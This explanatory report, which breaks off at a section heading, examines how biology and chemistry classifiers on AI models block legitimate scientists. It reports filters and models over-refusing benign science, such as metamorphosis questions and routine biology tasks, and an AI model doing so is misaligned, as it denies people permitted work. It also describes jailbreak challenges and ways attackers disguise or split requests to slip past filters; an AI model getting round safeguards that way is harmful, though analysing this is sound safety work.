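# What Biology and Chemistry Safeguards on AI Models Cost Legitimate Scientists

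## Why some AI models are released behind biology and chemistry filters

Large language models, which run chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, learn a lot of biology and chemistry from the papers, books and web pages in their training data. Researchers use them to search the literature, analyse data and design molecules. Some of that knowledge would also help a person trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, so since 2025 both companies have released some of their strongest models behind automated filters that block answers to requests too close to weapons work. The filters act on the content of a request, and the same question can come from a vaccine laboratory or from someone who intends harm, so developers have begun to vet some researchers in advance and exempt them.

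Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for filtering biology ahead of many other dangerous subjects. First, a virus can spread far beyond its first target, so a successful attack could do unusually severe damage. Second, the material obstacles have shrunk, because synthetic DNA has become cheaper, reagent kits are standard, and ordinary laboratory equipment is easy to get. Attackers are therefore held back more by missing know-how, which a language model can supply. Anthropic considers such an attack a low-probability, high-impact scenario and acknowledges that its own staff disagree about the size of the risk.

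### Dual use, uplift and the thresholds

Dual-use research is scientific work whose methods or results could serve both medicine and weapons. Anthropic gave an example when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Gene therapies use adeno-associated viruses, which cause no disease, to carry DNA into cells. Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, and the strongest of them did better than software built specially for proteins. A company developing gene therapies would want that skill, and Anthropic argued that somebody designing a dangerous virus would want it too.

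Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could achieve without it, so it depends on what that person already knows and can look up. A model that only repeats alarming information already available in libraries and on the internet adds little. To measure uplift, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts gave much higher scores to the plans written with Claude's help, especially those written with Claude Opus 4, the company's leading model of 2025. This trial tested only written plans. In a 2024 pilot in a real laboratory, where eight people followed fairly basic protocols, Anthropic saw no uplift, although even the participants without Claude did surprisingly well.

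A capability threshold turns findings like these into a rule. It is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance by a developer, at which stronger safeguards become a condition of release. Anthropic's thresholds belong to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments that the company wrote for itself. Two of them concern chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic defined both in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the technical report that accompanied their release:

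- A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The weapons in question are ones that already exist.
- A model has CB-2 capabilities if it can stand in for the rare human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons of that kind. The test is whether a well-resourced team could use the model to get all the way from design to deployment, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a handful of world-leading specialists.

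The two definitions cover different people as well as different weapons. CB-1 concerns a beginner, while CB-2 concerns a team that has money and training but lacks one irreplaceable member.

OpenAI's comparable document, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" level for biology and chemistry that is similar to CB-1. A model reaches the High level by giving meaningful help to a novice with some relevant training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat.

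The companies set these thresholds themselves and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the recent changes to the policy. The journalist Billy Perrigo pointed out in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the policy is voluntary, that Anthropic judges its own compliance, and that a breach would carry no penalty except perhaps damage to its reputation.

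### From a test result to a release

A developer that finds a dangerous capability in a new model can still release the model after adding safeguards and arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Developers first run tests, many of them on a version of the model without safeguards. For Mythos 5, Anthropic had experts try to plan attacks with the model's help, ran uplift trials, and set automated tasks in virology and sequence design. The strongest sign of CB-2 ability came from a benign exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs without a specialist in plant disease beat all three pairs with one, and the graders estimated that the work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI. However, the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers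 thought were new, and it continued with plans after detecting flaws in them. Nobody had tested its biological designs in a laboratory.

Anthropic decided to treat Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and applied the safeguards, although it found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model had reached that threshold. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

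The safeguards for CB-1 include real-time filters, controls over who may hold an exemption, rewards for outsiders who report ways to bypass the filters, and security against theft of the model. Because the model came close to the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic added a second set of filters that covers frontier biology research much more widely. The filters that most scientists run into are therefore based on a threshold that Anthropic judges the model has not crossed.

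The developer then has to argue that the residual risk, meaning the risk of misuse that remains with both safeguards and exemptions in place, is acceptable. Anthropic made this argument in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). It conceded that it could not quantify the danger on any solid statistical basis, so it set itself the qualitative test of identifying the most likely paths by which a model could help someone to a weapon and putting significant obstacles in them. It assumed that a beginner would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. An attacker would therefore want a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on most questions in a subject, and the evidence consists largely of attempts to find one. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version of the filter on the first of eight questions. Four of them got past it on all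 eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work.

That is decent evidence that such filters slow people down. The finished product used smaller filters, which Anthropic tried to make less likely to block harmless requests, so the evidence about those is weaker. Anthropic also acknowledged that its protection is weaker against an attacker who needs only a few answers.

Anthropic's risk assessment ends in a qualitative judgment. For Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the company rated the catastrophic risk from known weapons as "low but still not negligible", and the risk from novel ones as low but higher than for any previous model, with significant uncertainty. It added that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unfiltered model, for instance by stealing it, which no filter on users' questions would prevent. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release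 despite these risks.

### What happens to one request

A classifier is a smaller model that screens requests and answers and blocks some of them. For example, a graduate student might upload a paper on a bacterial toxin to Fable 5.1, the September 2026 version of the model, and ask for a summary of the methods.

The classifier checks the question together with everything else the main model reads. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, this includes attached files, notes saved from earlier conversations, web search results and material from connected programs. A paragraph in the PDF can therefore trigger a block even if the student's own words are harmless. If nothing triggers a block, the main model starts to answer, but checking continues as the text appears, so the answer can stop partway through.

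What happens after a block depends on the product. In Claude's apps, a less capable model answers the request instead, which is called a fallback. For biology and chemistry, that model is now Claude Opus 5. A notice explains the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with Opus 5 until the student switches back, which may trigger the filter again because the original request is still in the conversation. If automatic switching is turned off, the conversation pauses instead. Laboratories that build Claude into their own software through the API get no fallback by default, so their blocked requests go unanswered unless they configure one themselves.

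Anthropic treats Opus 5, too, as having CB-1 capabilities and gives it filters of its own, so the student's request can be blocked again after falling back to it. All of the company's recent leading models have a narrow filter for known weapons, and only the strongest also have a much wider one for dual-use biology. The fallback avoids the wider filter but leaves the student with a weaker model.

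Classifiers, including email spam filters, make two kinds of mistakes. In an AI model, a false positive is a block on a request that the filter's own rules were meant to allow, much as a spam filter might send a landlord's letter to the junk folder. A false negative is a request that gets through although the rules were meant to block it, like a forged bank message that reaches the inbox. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and its twin, Mythos 5.1, applies the term "false positive" in the same way, to "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Developers also block some harmless requests on purpose, and those do not count as false positives.

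### From Claude Opus 4 to Fable 5.2

As a precaution, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter safeguards that it had not applied to any earlier model. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told Perrigo that Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was dangerous, but could not rule it out. The filters were narrow at first, and Kaplan said they did not cover some lesser bioweapons: "We're trying to really narrowly target the most pernicious." A model that refused too much would have been less useful than its rivals, and Anthropic could have lost customers.

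OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe harm.

By 2026 Anthropic no longer thought narrow filters were enough. When it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, it gave two reasons: well-resourced attackers might seek help with highly risky research, and models had become better at real scientific tasks. A filter meant to stop beginners can concentrate on questions about known weapons, but one meant to stop an expert team has to cover the questions that experts ask. Most of the people who ask those questions are doing ordinary science.

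Anthropic offered the same underlying model under two sets of safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 went to the general public with broad filters that sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic described these filters as overly broad and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner. The classifiers for all subjects, including cybersecurity, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but this overall rate is a poor guide to how often they stopped biologists. Mythos 5 had some of the filters lifted and went first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic promised access for selected biology researchers in the following weeks.

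The filters have since become more precise, but they remain broad. Anthropic updated the biology classifier in August 2026, but its help page still advised against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research and drug development. In September the company again judged that the new model fell short of CB-2, and again kept the broad biology filters. Fable 5.2 followed in November. According to Anthropic, it blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor in early testing (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). It still blocks most biology research tasks, but organisations that need more access can apply for Mythos through a life sciences verification programme.

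This arrangement raises the questions of how the filters hinder legitimate scientists and how the risk of misuse changes when developers exempt some of them.

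## What counts as a wrongly refused scientific question

A virologist whose question goes to a weaker model will probably call the block an error. Anthropic may reply that the filter worked as designed. Both can be right, because people use the phrase "false positive" for three different events:

- A mistake is a block on a request that the rules allow. The classifier simply got it wrong.
- A safety-margin block stops a request that is very probably benign. The developer blocks it on purpose because it lies close to dangerous ones.
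- A dual-use block stops a request that the rules do cover, such as a question about altering a virus, although most people who send it are doing legitimate work.

Strictly speaking, a false positive is a mistake by the classifier, but Anthropic's usage varies. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's account of an update it made in August, first limits the term to cases where the classifier flags content outside its scope, but later also applies it to very low-risk requests inside the safety margin. *Made with Fable 5.1*, also from Anthropic, defines the term more loosely, as any flag on benign content.

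The definition of a wrongful refusal affects the false-positive figures that companies publish. In the announcement of Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the model is now allowed to search software for vulnerabilities. Some of the reduction therefore comes from the rule change and would have happened even if the classifier had become no more accurate.

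It can also affect what a laboratory pays. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point. The company says it charges to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters, and that biology is among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. If that rate counts only requests blocked by mistake, it can stay low even when a virologist is repeatedly charged for blocked questions.

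### How the rules draw the line

Anthropic illustrates the August update with a diagram that places biology requests along a line, from clearly benign on the left, through dual-use, to clearly harmful on the right. A safety margin lies between the benign and dual-use requests. Everything to the right of the classifier boundary goes to the weaker model. The broad filters of the June launch put that boundary far to the left, and in August Anthropic moved it to the right. Many more benign requests now get through, while dual-use requests still go to the weaker model.

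The boundary depends on what Anthropic calls a constitution, a set of plain-language rules for what the classifier should block and allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and gives a short example for chemical weapons. In that example, harmless requests include explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while harmful ones include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production.

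The classifiers learn these rules from examples. The researchers had a language model without safeguards write questions and answers for the categories on both lists. They created more examples by translating and rewording these and adding known jailbreak techniques, then trained the classifiers on all the examples and a large stock of harmless text. After each token (a word or part of a word), the classifier that reads answers produces a new score estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. The answer stops once the score passes a set threshold.

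Each kind of block has a different cause. Mistaken blocks happen because the classifier can misjudge questions unlike its training examples and has to judge answers before they are complete. Safety-margin blocks come from the developer, who can define the harmful categories broadly or set the blocking threshold low. Dual-use blocks happen when the classifier correctly places a request in a category on the harmful list, so they can occur even when the developer has added no extra caution.

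Sharma and colleagues consider a list of permitted content essential for limiting excessive refusals. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an openly available classifier, includes a longer list. It permits chemistry education, laboratory safety, the history of chemical weapons and the treaties against them, and general concepts in public health, epidemiology and biosafety. Most of the permitted scientific items in both papers involve explaining or discussing science, while the harmful items in the chemistry example involve doing it. This distinction is a reasonable way to tell a school pupil from someone making a weapon, but working chemists also acquire, purify and scale up chemicals, and some lawfully do so with restricted ones.

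### Hard cases

In July 2026, X users posted screenshots of Fable 5 flagging questions about mitochondria and about how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) describes several of them. Given where the boundary stood in July, these were probably safety-margin blocks, even though they look like obvious mistakes. The notice on the user's screen called the safeguards "intentionally broad". The August update was supposed to let educational questions through, so the same block would now be a mistake, though it would look no different to a pupil.

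Anthropic named the interpretation of lab results as one of the everyday uses that its August update should make easier, so blocking a question about a routine cholesterol test is now a mistake. A blood test from a poisoning case is harder to classify. Anthropic says healthcare professionals will get more support with clinical tasks, but also that toxicology requests still fall back to the weaker model. It does not explain which applies when a doctor asks what a toxin is doing to a patient. Until a developer resolves such an overlap, nobody can say whether the block is a mistake or a dual-use block.

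Live vaccines are a clearer case, and Anthropic uses them to explain why it blocks dual-use biology. Making one requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so a vaccine researcher who asks for help growing it wants something a weapons team would also want. If Fable 5 passes the question to a weaker model, the classifier has worked correctly, but a legitimate scientist has lost the better answer.

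Captopril, another of Anthropic's examples, is a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it after isolating toxic components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. A student's question about how they discovered the drug is educational, and blocking it would be a mistake. A chemist who wanted help today isolating venom components and turning one into a medicine would fall under the restrictions on toxicology and drug design. Both requests involve the same subject, so a list of sensitive subjects is not enough to tell them apart.

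Captopril also looks like an easier case now than it would have at the time, because we know the work led to a useful medicine. A scientist starting such a project has only a toxin and a plan to study it. Similar work can cause alarm. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) includes the automated design of toxic venom peptides among the potentially dangerous research that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026.

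Pesticide research is a close parallel in chemistry. Many insecticides are organophosphates, as are the main nerve agents, and both act on the same enzyme in the nervous system. A toxicologist who studies how these insecticides harm farm workers therefore has to ask about the mechanism that makes nerve agents deadly. Rules like those in the chemistry example should allow a general explanation of that mechanism and block help with purifying a restricted compound. Much of the toxicologist's work, such as comparing the effects of related compounds, falls between the two.

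International treaties list controlled chemicals, which at least gives whoever writes the rules for chemistry something firm to refer to. But some of the listed chemicals have large civilian uses, and the lists are little help with a compound nobody has made before.

Other chemistry refusals are much harder to defend. *Forbidden Science* (2025), which presents a set of questions for testing refusals, was partly a response to an Anthropic restriction on discussing chemical methods for recycling plastic. The stated concern was that the same chemicals could harm the environment. If the rule behind that refusal concerned weapons, the refusal was a mistake. It may have come from the model itself rather than a classifier, since language models are also trained to decline some requests. The newest models seem to make few errors of this kind. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign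 requests on sensitive topics, so a scientist who is often blocked on Fable 5.1 is probably running into the classifier.

### Why the text of a question is not enough

*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, explains that dual-use blocks exist because the same query can be beneficial when a biology researcher sends it and dangerous when a malicious person does.

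Whether blocking a question is wrong depends on who sent it and what that person would do with the answer. Suppose a vaccine researcher and an attacker send Fable 5 exactly the same question, with nothing else in the conversation. The text doesn't show who sent it or how they would use the answer, so a classifier that reads only text must block both people or allow both. More training cannot help, because the two inputs are identical. At most, the classifier could estimate how much harm the answer might do if misused and how often people with bad intentions ask the question.

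The vaccine researcher and the attacker ask the same question, but judged by intent, the researcher's belongs near the benign end of Anthropic's diagram and the attacker's at the harmful end. The diagram makes this hard to see because it gives each request a fixed position.

This argument applies only to some requests. A question about mitochondria is harmless whoever asks it, and a few requests have hardly any use except in making a weapon. A classifier can handle both kinds from the text alone. Requests between these extremes are harder to classify, and an attacker has good reason to stick to them. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that somebody can split a large project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks, so even a project with an obvious purpose may produce few questions that reveal it.

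Classifiers also read the files, notes and earlier messages that accompany a question, and this context carries information. A request that comes with a laboratory's protocols and a draft vaccine paper looks different from the same request on its own. Users can also state their purpose, and most people who say they are vaccine researchers probably are.

This evidence is weak because nearly all of it comes from the user. Anthropic warned in its August account that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. If a job title were enough to get past the filter, anyone who wanted to get past it would claim one, and titles would soon be worthless as evidence. The main model offers little protection against this, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

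Context is more useful as a reason for suspicion than for trust, because a careful attacker can have a clean record too. At the June launch, Anthropic announced that it would store business customers' traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. A pattern of concealment can reveal something that no single question would, but a scientist in a country where Claude is unavailable might hide their location just to use it. Anthropic has banned users for combining sensitive research with concealment but, according to Tom's Guide, admitted that it could not tell whether their intentions were benign.

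*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes the problem as a lack of trustworthy information about who is making a request and why. A user can write anything in a prompt, but cannot so easily invent a record held by an employer or a certifying body. In the paper's example, a user asks about viral surface proteins. The system would recognise that the question belongs to a high-risk category and check whether the user has the required biosafety certification before answering. A vaccine researcher and an attacker without the certification could then send the same prompt and get different results. Verification reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it, because a certificate is evidence of training, and a trained person can still have bad intentions.

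### What would remove each kind of block

Anthropic's August classifier update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. For the update, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It then produced new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that the classifier still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic says most of the requests that no longer trigger a fallback were ones it already considered benign.

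Anthropic kept its block on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and further gains in classifier accuracy would not lift it. Even a perfect classifier, which would need no safety margin, would block every dual-use question that the rules prohibit. It might block more of them than today's classifier does, because it would catch any that now get through by mistake. A more accurate classifier could therefore leave virologists with less access.

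Changing the rule would help the virologist, but the change would apply to everyone. When Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, it allowed this for attackers as well as defenders. It could likewise permit some toxicology questions. That would be sensible where the answers would give an attacker little beyond what is already in textbooks, but it is much harder to justify for the questions on which the strongest models are most useful.

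Otherwise the developer has to find out who is asking. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the company deliberately puts safety first in dual-use cases, and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. It does not call this a malfunction, and it offers these researchers a less restricted version of OpenAI's services after vetting. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires applicants to give a verifiable identity, an organisational affiliation and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. OpenAI can then answer the same question differently depending on who asks it.

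## Why most blocked questions come from legitimate users

Even when a biology filter is accurate, almost everyone it blocks can be a legitimate user, because attackers are rare. Similarly, when very few people have a disease, most of those who test positive in screening are healthy, even if the test is good.

### Rare attackers, frequent blocks

Three quantities determine how a filter's blocks divide between attackers and everyone else:

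- The base rate, p, is the share of all requests that come from people who intend harm.
- The detection rate, t, is the share of those requests that the filter blocks.
- The false-positive rate, f, is the share of all other requests that the filter blocks too.

Here f must cover every block on someone with no bad intent, including safety-margin and dual-use blocks, so it is broader than the strict meaning of "false positive".

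Out of N requests, pN come from people who intend harm, and the filter blocks tpN of them. The other (1 − p)N come from everyone else, and the filter blocks f(1 − p)N of those. Divide the false blocks by the true ones and N cancels out:

false blocks per true block = f(1 − p) / (tp)

In a hypothetical case, a developer receives 1,000,000 biology requests, 10 of them from people planning harm. Its filter blocks 95% of those 10 and only 1% of the rest. On average, it correctly blocks 9.5 requests and wrongly blocks about 10,000, or roughly 1,050 wrong blocks for each correct one. If you knew only that the filter had blocked a request, you should be about 99.9% sure that the sender meant no harm.

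Better detection barely changes the ratio of false blocks to true ones. If the filter caught all 10 harmful requests, there would still be 1,000 false blocks for each true one. Lowering f helps much more. If f fell by as much as the 85% drop in biology fallbacks that Anthropic reported in August, the example would have about 1,500 false blocks, or 8,500 fewer. False blocks would still outnumber true ones by about 158 to 1. For the two to be equal, the filter could block only about one harmless request in 105,000.

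Ten in a million is only an illustration, and neither of Anthropic's two papers on its classifiers estimates the real base rate. The rate may be higher when counted per request than per person, since an attacker who needs dozens of answers has to send dozens of questions. The next table keeps the detection rate at 95% and varies the other two numbers.

| Harmful requests per million | False blocks per true block if f = 1% | False blocks per true block if f = 0.15% |
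|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,053 | 158 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.04 | 0.16 |

If a safeguard blocks 1% of legitimate requests, legitimate users get most of the blocks unless more than about 1% of all requests come from people planning harm. For a general-purpose chatbot, the share is very unlikely to be close to that high.

The filter in the example still stops nearly all the harmful requests. Whether that justifies 10,000 false blocks depends on what the attackers would have done with the answers, which is something to assess as part of the release decision.

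### Moving the cut-off

A classifier gives each question a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off above which the filter blocks a question. A lower cut-off catches more attackers but also blocks more scientists. Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible cut-off produces a receiver operating characteristic curve. Changing the cut-off only moves the filter to a different point on this curve.

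Catching the last few attackers usually requires blocking the most harmless requests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that lowering the cut-off in the example raises detection from 95% to 99% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 10%. The filter then catches 0.4 more harmful requests on average and blocks about 90,000 more harmless ones.

A low published refusal rate partly reflects limits that the developer chose. For their 2025 system, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of cut-offs for the classifier that reads questions and the one that reads answers. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreak attempts while staying within three limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate for longer conversations, and the rate for single questions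 could be at most 5%. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts for testing excessive refusal, the classifiers could add at most 5 percentage points.

Only a better classifier can both catch more attackers and block fewer scientists. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives on chemistry questions while catching the same share of attacks. Training on examples of permitted content also improved detection by more than 40% under fixed limits on false positives.

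*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) improved further on this by checking exchanges in two stages. A detector that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The detector can refer exchanges on weak suspicion because a referral doesn't interrupt the user. In a month of traffic, it referred about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged only 0.05% of queries for refusal.

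A fall in refusals could mean that a company has improved its classifier or merely raised the cut-off, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing how detection changed as well. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models on protein-design prompts in matched sets of three. Each set kept the task the same and changed the target, from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen to one from a tightly regulated agent or a toxin. The study then calculated Youden's J, which is the refusal rate for the most sensitive targets minus the rate for the ordinary proteins. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero.

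Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower on this test than its predecessors. It had become stricter about harmless proteins without refusing any more of the most sensitive prompts. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusals.

These scores measure how well a system detects sensitive targets, not attackers, because even the most sensitive prompts in the main test had a legitimate research purpose. Youden's J also weights the two error rates equally, but when attackers are rare, a one-point increase in the false positive rate affects far more people than a one-point increase in the detection rate.

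A filter that blocked at random would block harmful and benign questions at the same rate. Some systems have done worse than that in tests. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and supporting software on routine analyses adapted from published biology and on fictional projects with a concealed hazard. Nearly all refused the routine work more often. In *SciHazard* (2026), another benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 74.8% of the benign scientific questions and 54.5% of the harmful ones.

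Neither result means that filters in daily use catch scientists more readily than attackers. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, many of the routine tasks contained alarming words, while the experts who wrote the hazardous tasks avoided obvious warning signs. But real use is roughly similar when an attacker is careful, because an honest toxicologist simply writes "toxin" and the attacker chooses words to avoid triggering the filter.

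### Why resisting evasion means blocking more

Developers care most about how often a classifier catches attackers who disguise their requests. The classifier might score a blunt request for help with a weapon very high and a disguised version much lower, close to ordinary research questions. To catch the disguised version, the developer has to lower the cut-off for blocking into that range, which also blocks the ordinary questions that score the same. The developer may need this lower cut-off even if hardly anyone tries to evade the filter.

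Sharma and colleagues' early prototype, built above all to withstand attack, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which is too much for any product sold to the general public. Better training and new cut-offs brought the false-positive rate down to about 1.74% in an improved version, which still did better than the prototype in automated tests against attacks. However, the human testers had worked on the prototype, so the improved version had not faced attackers working specifically against it.

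The classifier also can't take back text the user has already read, which is another reason to block early. One misleadingly high score can then stop a harmless answer halfway through. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging scores over neighbouring words, so a brief spike is less likely to end an answer.

### What the published rates measured

Anthropic's best-known figure for how much its classifiers increase refusals comes from the 2025 paper by Sharma and colleagues. They compared refusals with and without the classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai's Free and Pro plans. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference of about 19 conversations. They noted that this was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. These classifiers enforced rules about chemical weapons only, and the sample left out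 laboratories that use Claude through the API.

The 0.05% in the 2026 paper is the share of queries that the system would have refused in Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues measured it in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a filter classifies real traffic without affecting what users see.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes this as a refusal rate on harmless queries and an 87% drop from the original system. The first description is slightly imprecise, because the paper's rate covers all queries, including harmful ones. If attackers are rare, this makes little difference, because almost every flagged query is harmless.

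The 87% figure deserves more suspicion because it compares extra refusals per conversation with flags per query, and the two systems had different rules. The 2026 paper also contains a closer comparison, in which Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic. Against that baseline, the new system reduced refusals by about a third. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one (0.038% and 0.036%), but the final system was much cheaper to run and resisted attacks better. Even this comparison is rough, because the systems did not all guard the same model.

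### How an overall rate hides the scientists

A refusal rate for all traffic understates how often biology requests are refused, because it includes millions of people who never ask about biology. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a filter refuses 0.1% of all requests, that 2% of requests are about biology, and that every refused request is about biology. Out of a million requests, 20,000 are about biology, and the filter refuses 1,000 of those, or 5%.

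Blocks can also be concentrated within biology. If professional laboratories send 2,000 of the biology requests and receive half of those blocks, a quarter of their requests are blocked, and the developer can still truthfully advertise an overall refusal rate of 0.1%.

Sharma and colleagues' results for chemistry show a real concentration of this kind. They tried the same chemical-weapons classifiers on four kinds of material.

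| Material | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions | 1.50% |
| Chemistry queries from WildChat | 3.4%, on top of the model's own refusals |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions | 26.05% |

The WildChat sample contained 1,000 queries that a Claude model had identified as about chemistry. Claude itself refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. That additional 3.4% is about nine times the increase in refusals for Claude.ai as a whole, and the increase for GPQA is nearly 70 times the Claude.ai figure.

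Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA result to a small classifier's limited understanding of science, and expect better models to lower the rate. This is plausible for mistaken blocks. But difficult exam questions don't represent a chemist's daily work well, because chemists also ask about procedures, suppliers and failed experiments. The rate in practice could be higher or lower than 26%.

Cunningham and colleagues give no such breakdown for the newer system. They say only that one component, a probe that reads the main model's internal activity, flagged benign scientific requests more often than the others did, but not how much more often. The probe contributes slightly more than half of the final score when the system takes a second look at an exchange. Blocking 0.05% of all traffic could be a trivial burden on scientists or a heavy one, depending on how the blocks are distributed.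 If every block fell on biology, 2.5% of biology requests would be blocked when biology makes up 2% of traffic, and 25% when it makes up 0.2%.

Neither paper reports the refusal rate among working biologists and chemists, which a laboratory would need to know before relying on one of these models. They also omit how much of the traffic concerned biology or chemistry, and whether the blocks affected many people once or a few people every day. Both papers came out before the broad biology filters of June 2026, so their rates apply to filters with a much narrower purpose.

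Developers could now measure how often their filters block scientists. Anthropic and OpenAI vet researchers for exemptions, so they know that some accounts belong to working scientists. With those users' consent, they could run the public filter on these accounts without enforcing it and publish how many requests it would have blocked. The result would probably be too high for scientists in general, because those who apply for exemptions tend to be the ones the filters block most. It would still be far more useful than an average across all users, including people asking for recipes.

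### Long automated analyses

A rate per request can also mislead a scientist who uses a model as an agent, which carries out a long task by itself. In a protein-design project, an agent might predict a structure, design a sequence, run a simulation and check the result, with many smaller steps in between. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step can end the whole run.

Suppose an analysis has 50 steps, each with a 1% chance of being blocked. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the filter would interrupt about 39% of such analyses.

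Sharma and colleagues use similar arithmetic to defend filters. In a simplified model of a 50-step weapons project, they assume classifiers make each step somewhat less likely to succeed, which lowers the attacker's chance of finishing about 100,000-fold. They warn that real steps are not independent, and the same warning applies to the scientist's 39%.

The steps of one project share a subject, a vocabulary and often the same files. The classifier rereads much of this material at each step, so whatever looked suspicious at step 3 is probably still there at step 4. An agent working on maize yields may never be blocked, while one working on a snake toxin may be blocked constantly. In the extreme case, the filter blocks every step of 1% of projects and never blocks the others. The average block rate per step is still 1%, but the filter interrupts only 1% of projects instead of 39%, and those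 projects cannot proceed at all.

Real projects probably fall in between. Wintermute and colleagues ran every task three times with each combination of model and software and found that refusals varied between runs. A shared subject therefore doesn't fully determine whether questions are refused, though subject and wording seem to matter a great deal. One of their routine tasks asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which is the kind of work used to develop antivenoms, and they note that the word "toxin" alone could trigger a refusal.

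Across the 16 combinations, refusal rates on the routine tasks ranged from 7% to 74%, and most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model had processed the task. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model refused another 4%. Because these rates count whole tasks, they are more relevant than per-query rates to a laboratory planning an automated analysis. However, the researchers chose the tasks to test refusals, so laboratories that rarely work with pathogens or toxins should expect fewer interruptions, and those that study almost nothing else may face more.

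## What the filters have cost scientists so far

Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case of filters interfering with biology work, because outsiders tested it within days of its release and Anthropic later published some figures. Its filter was extremely broad in June 2026 and much narrower by August. There is far less evidence on how much research it delayed.

### Fable 5 from June to August 2026

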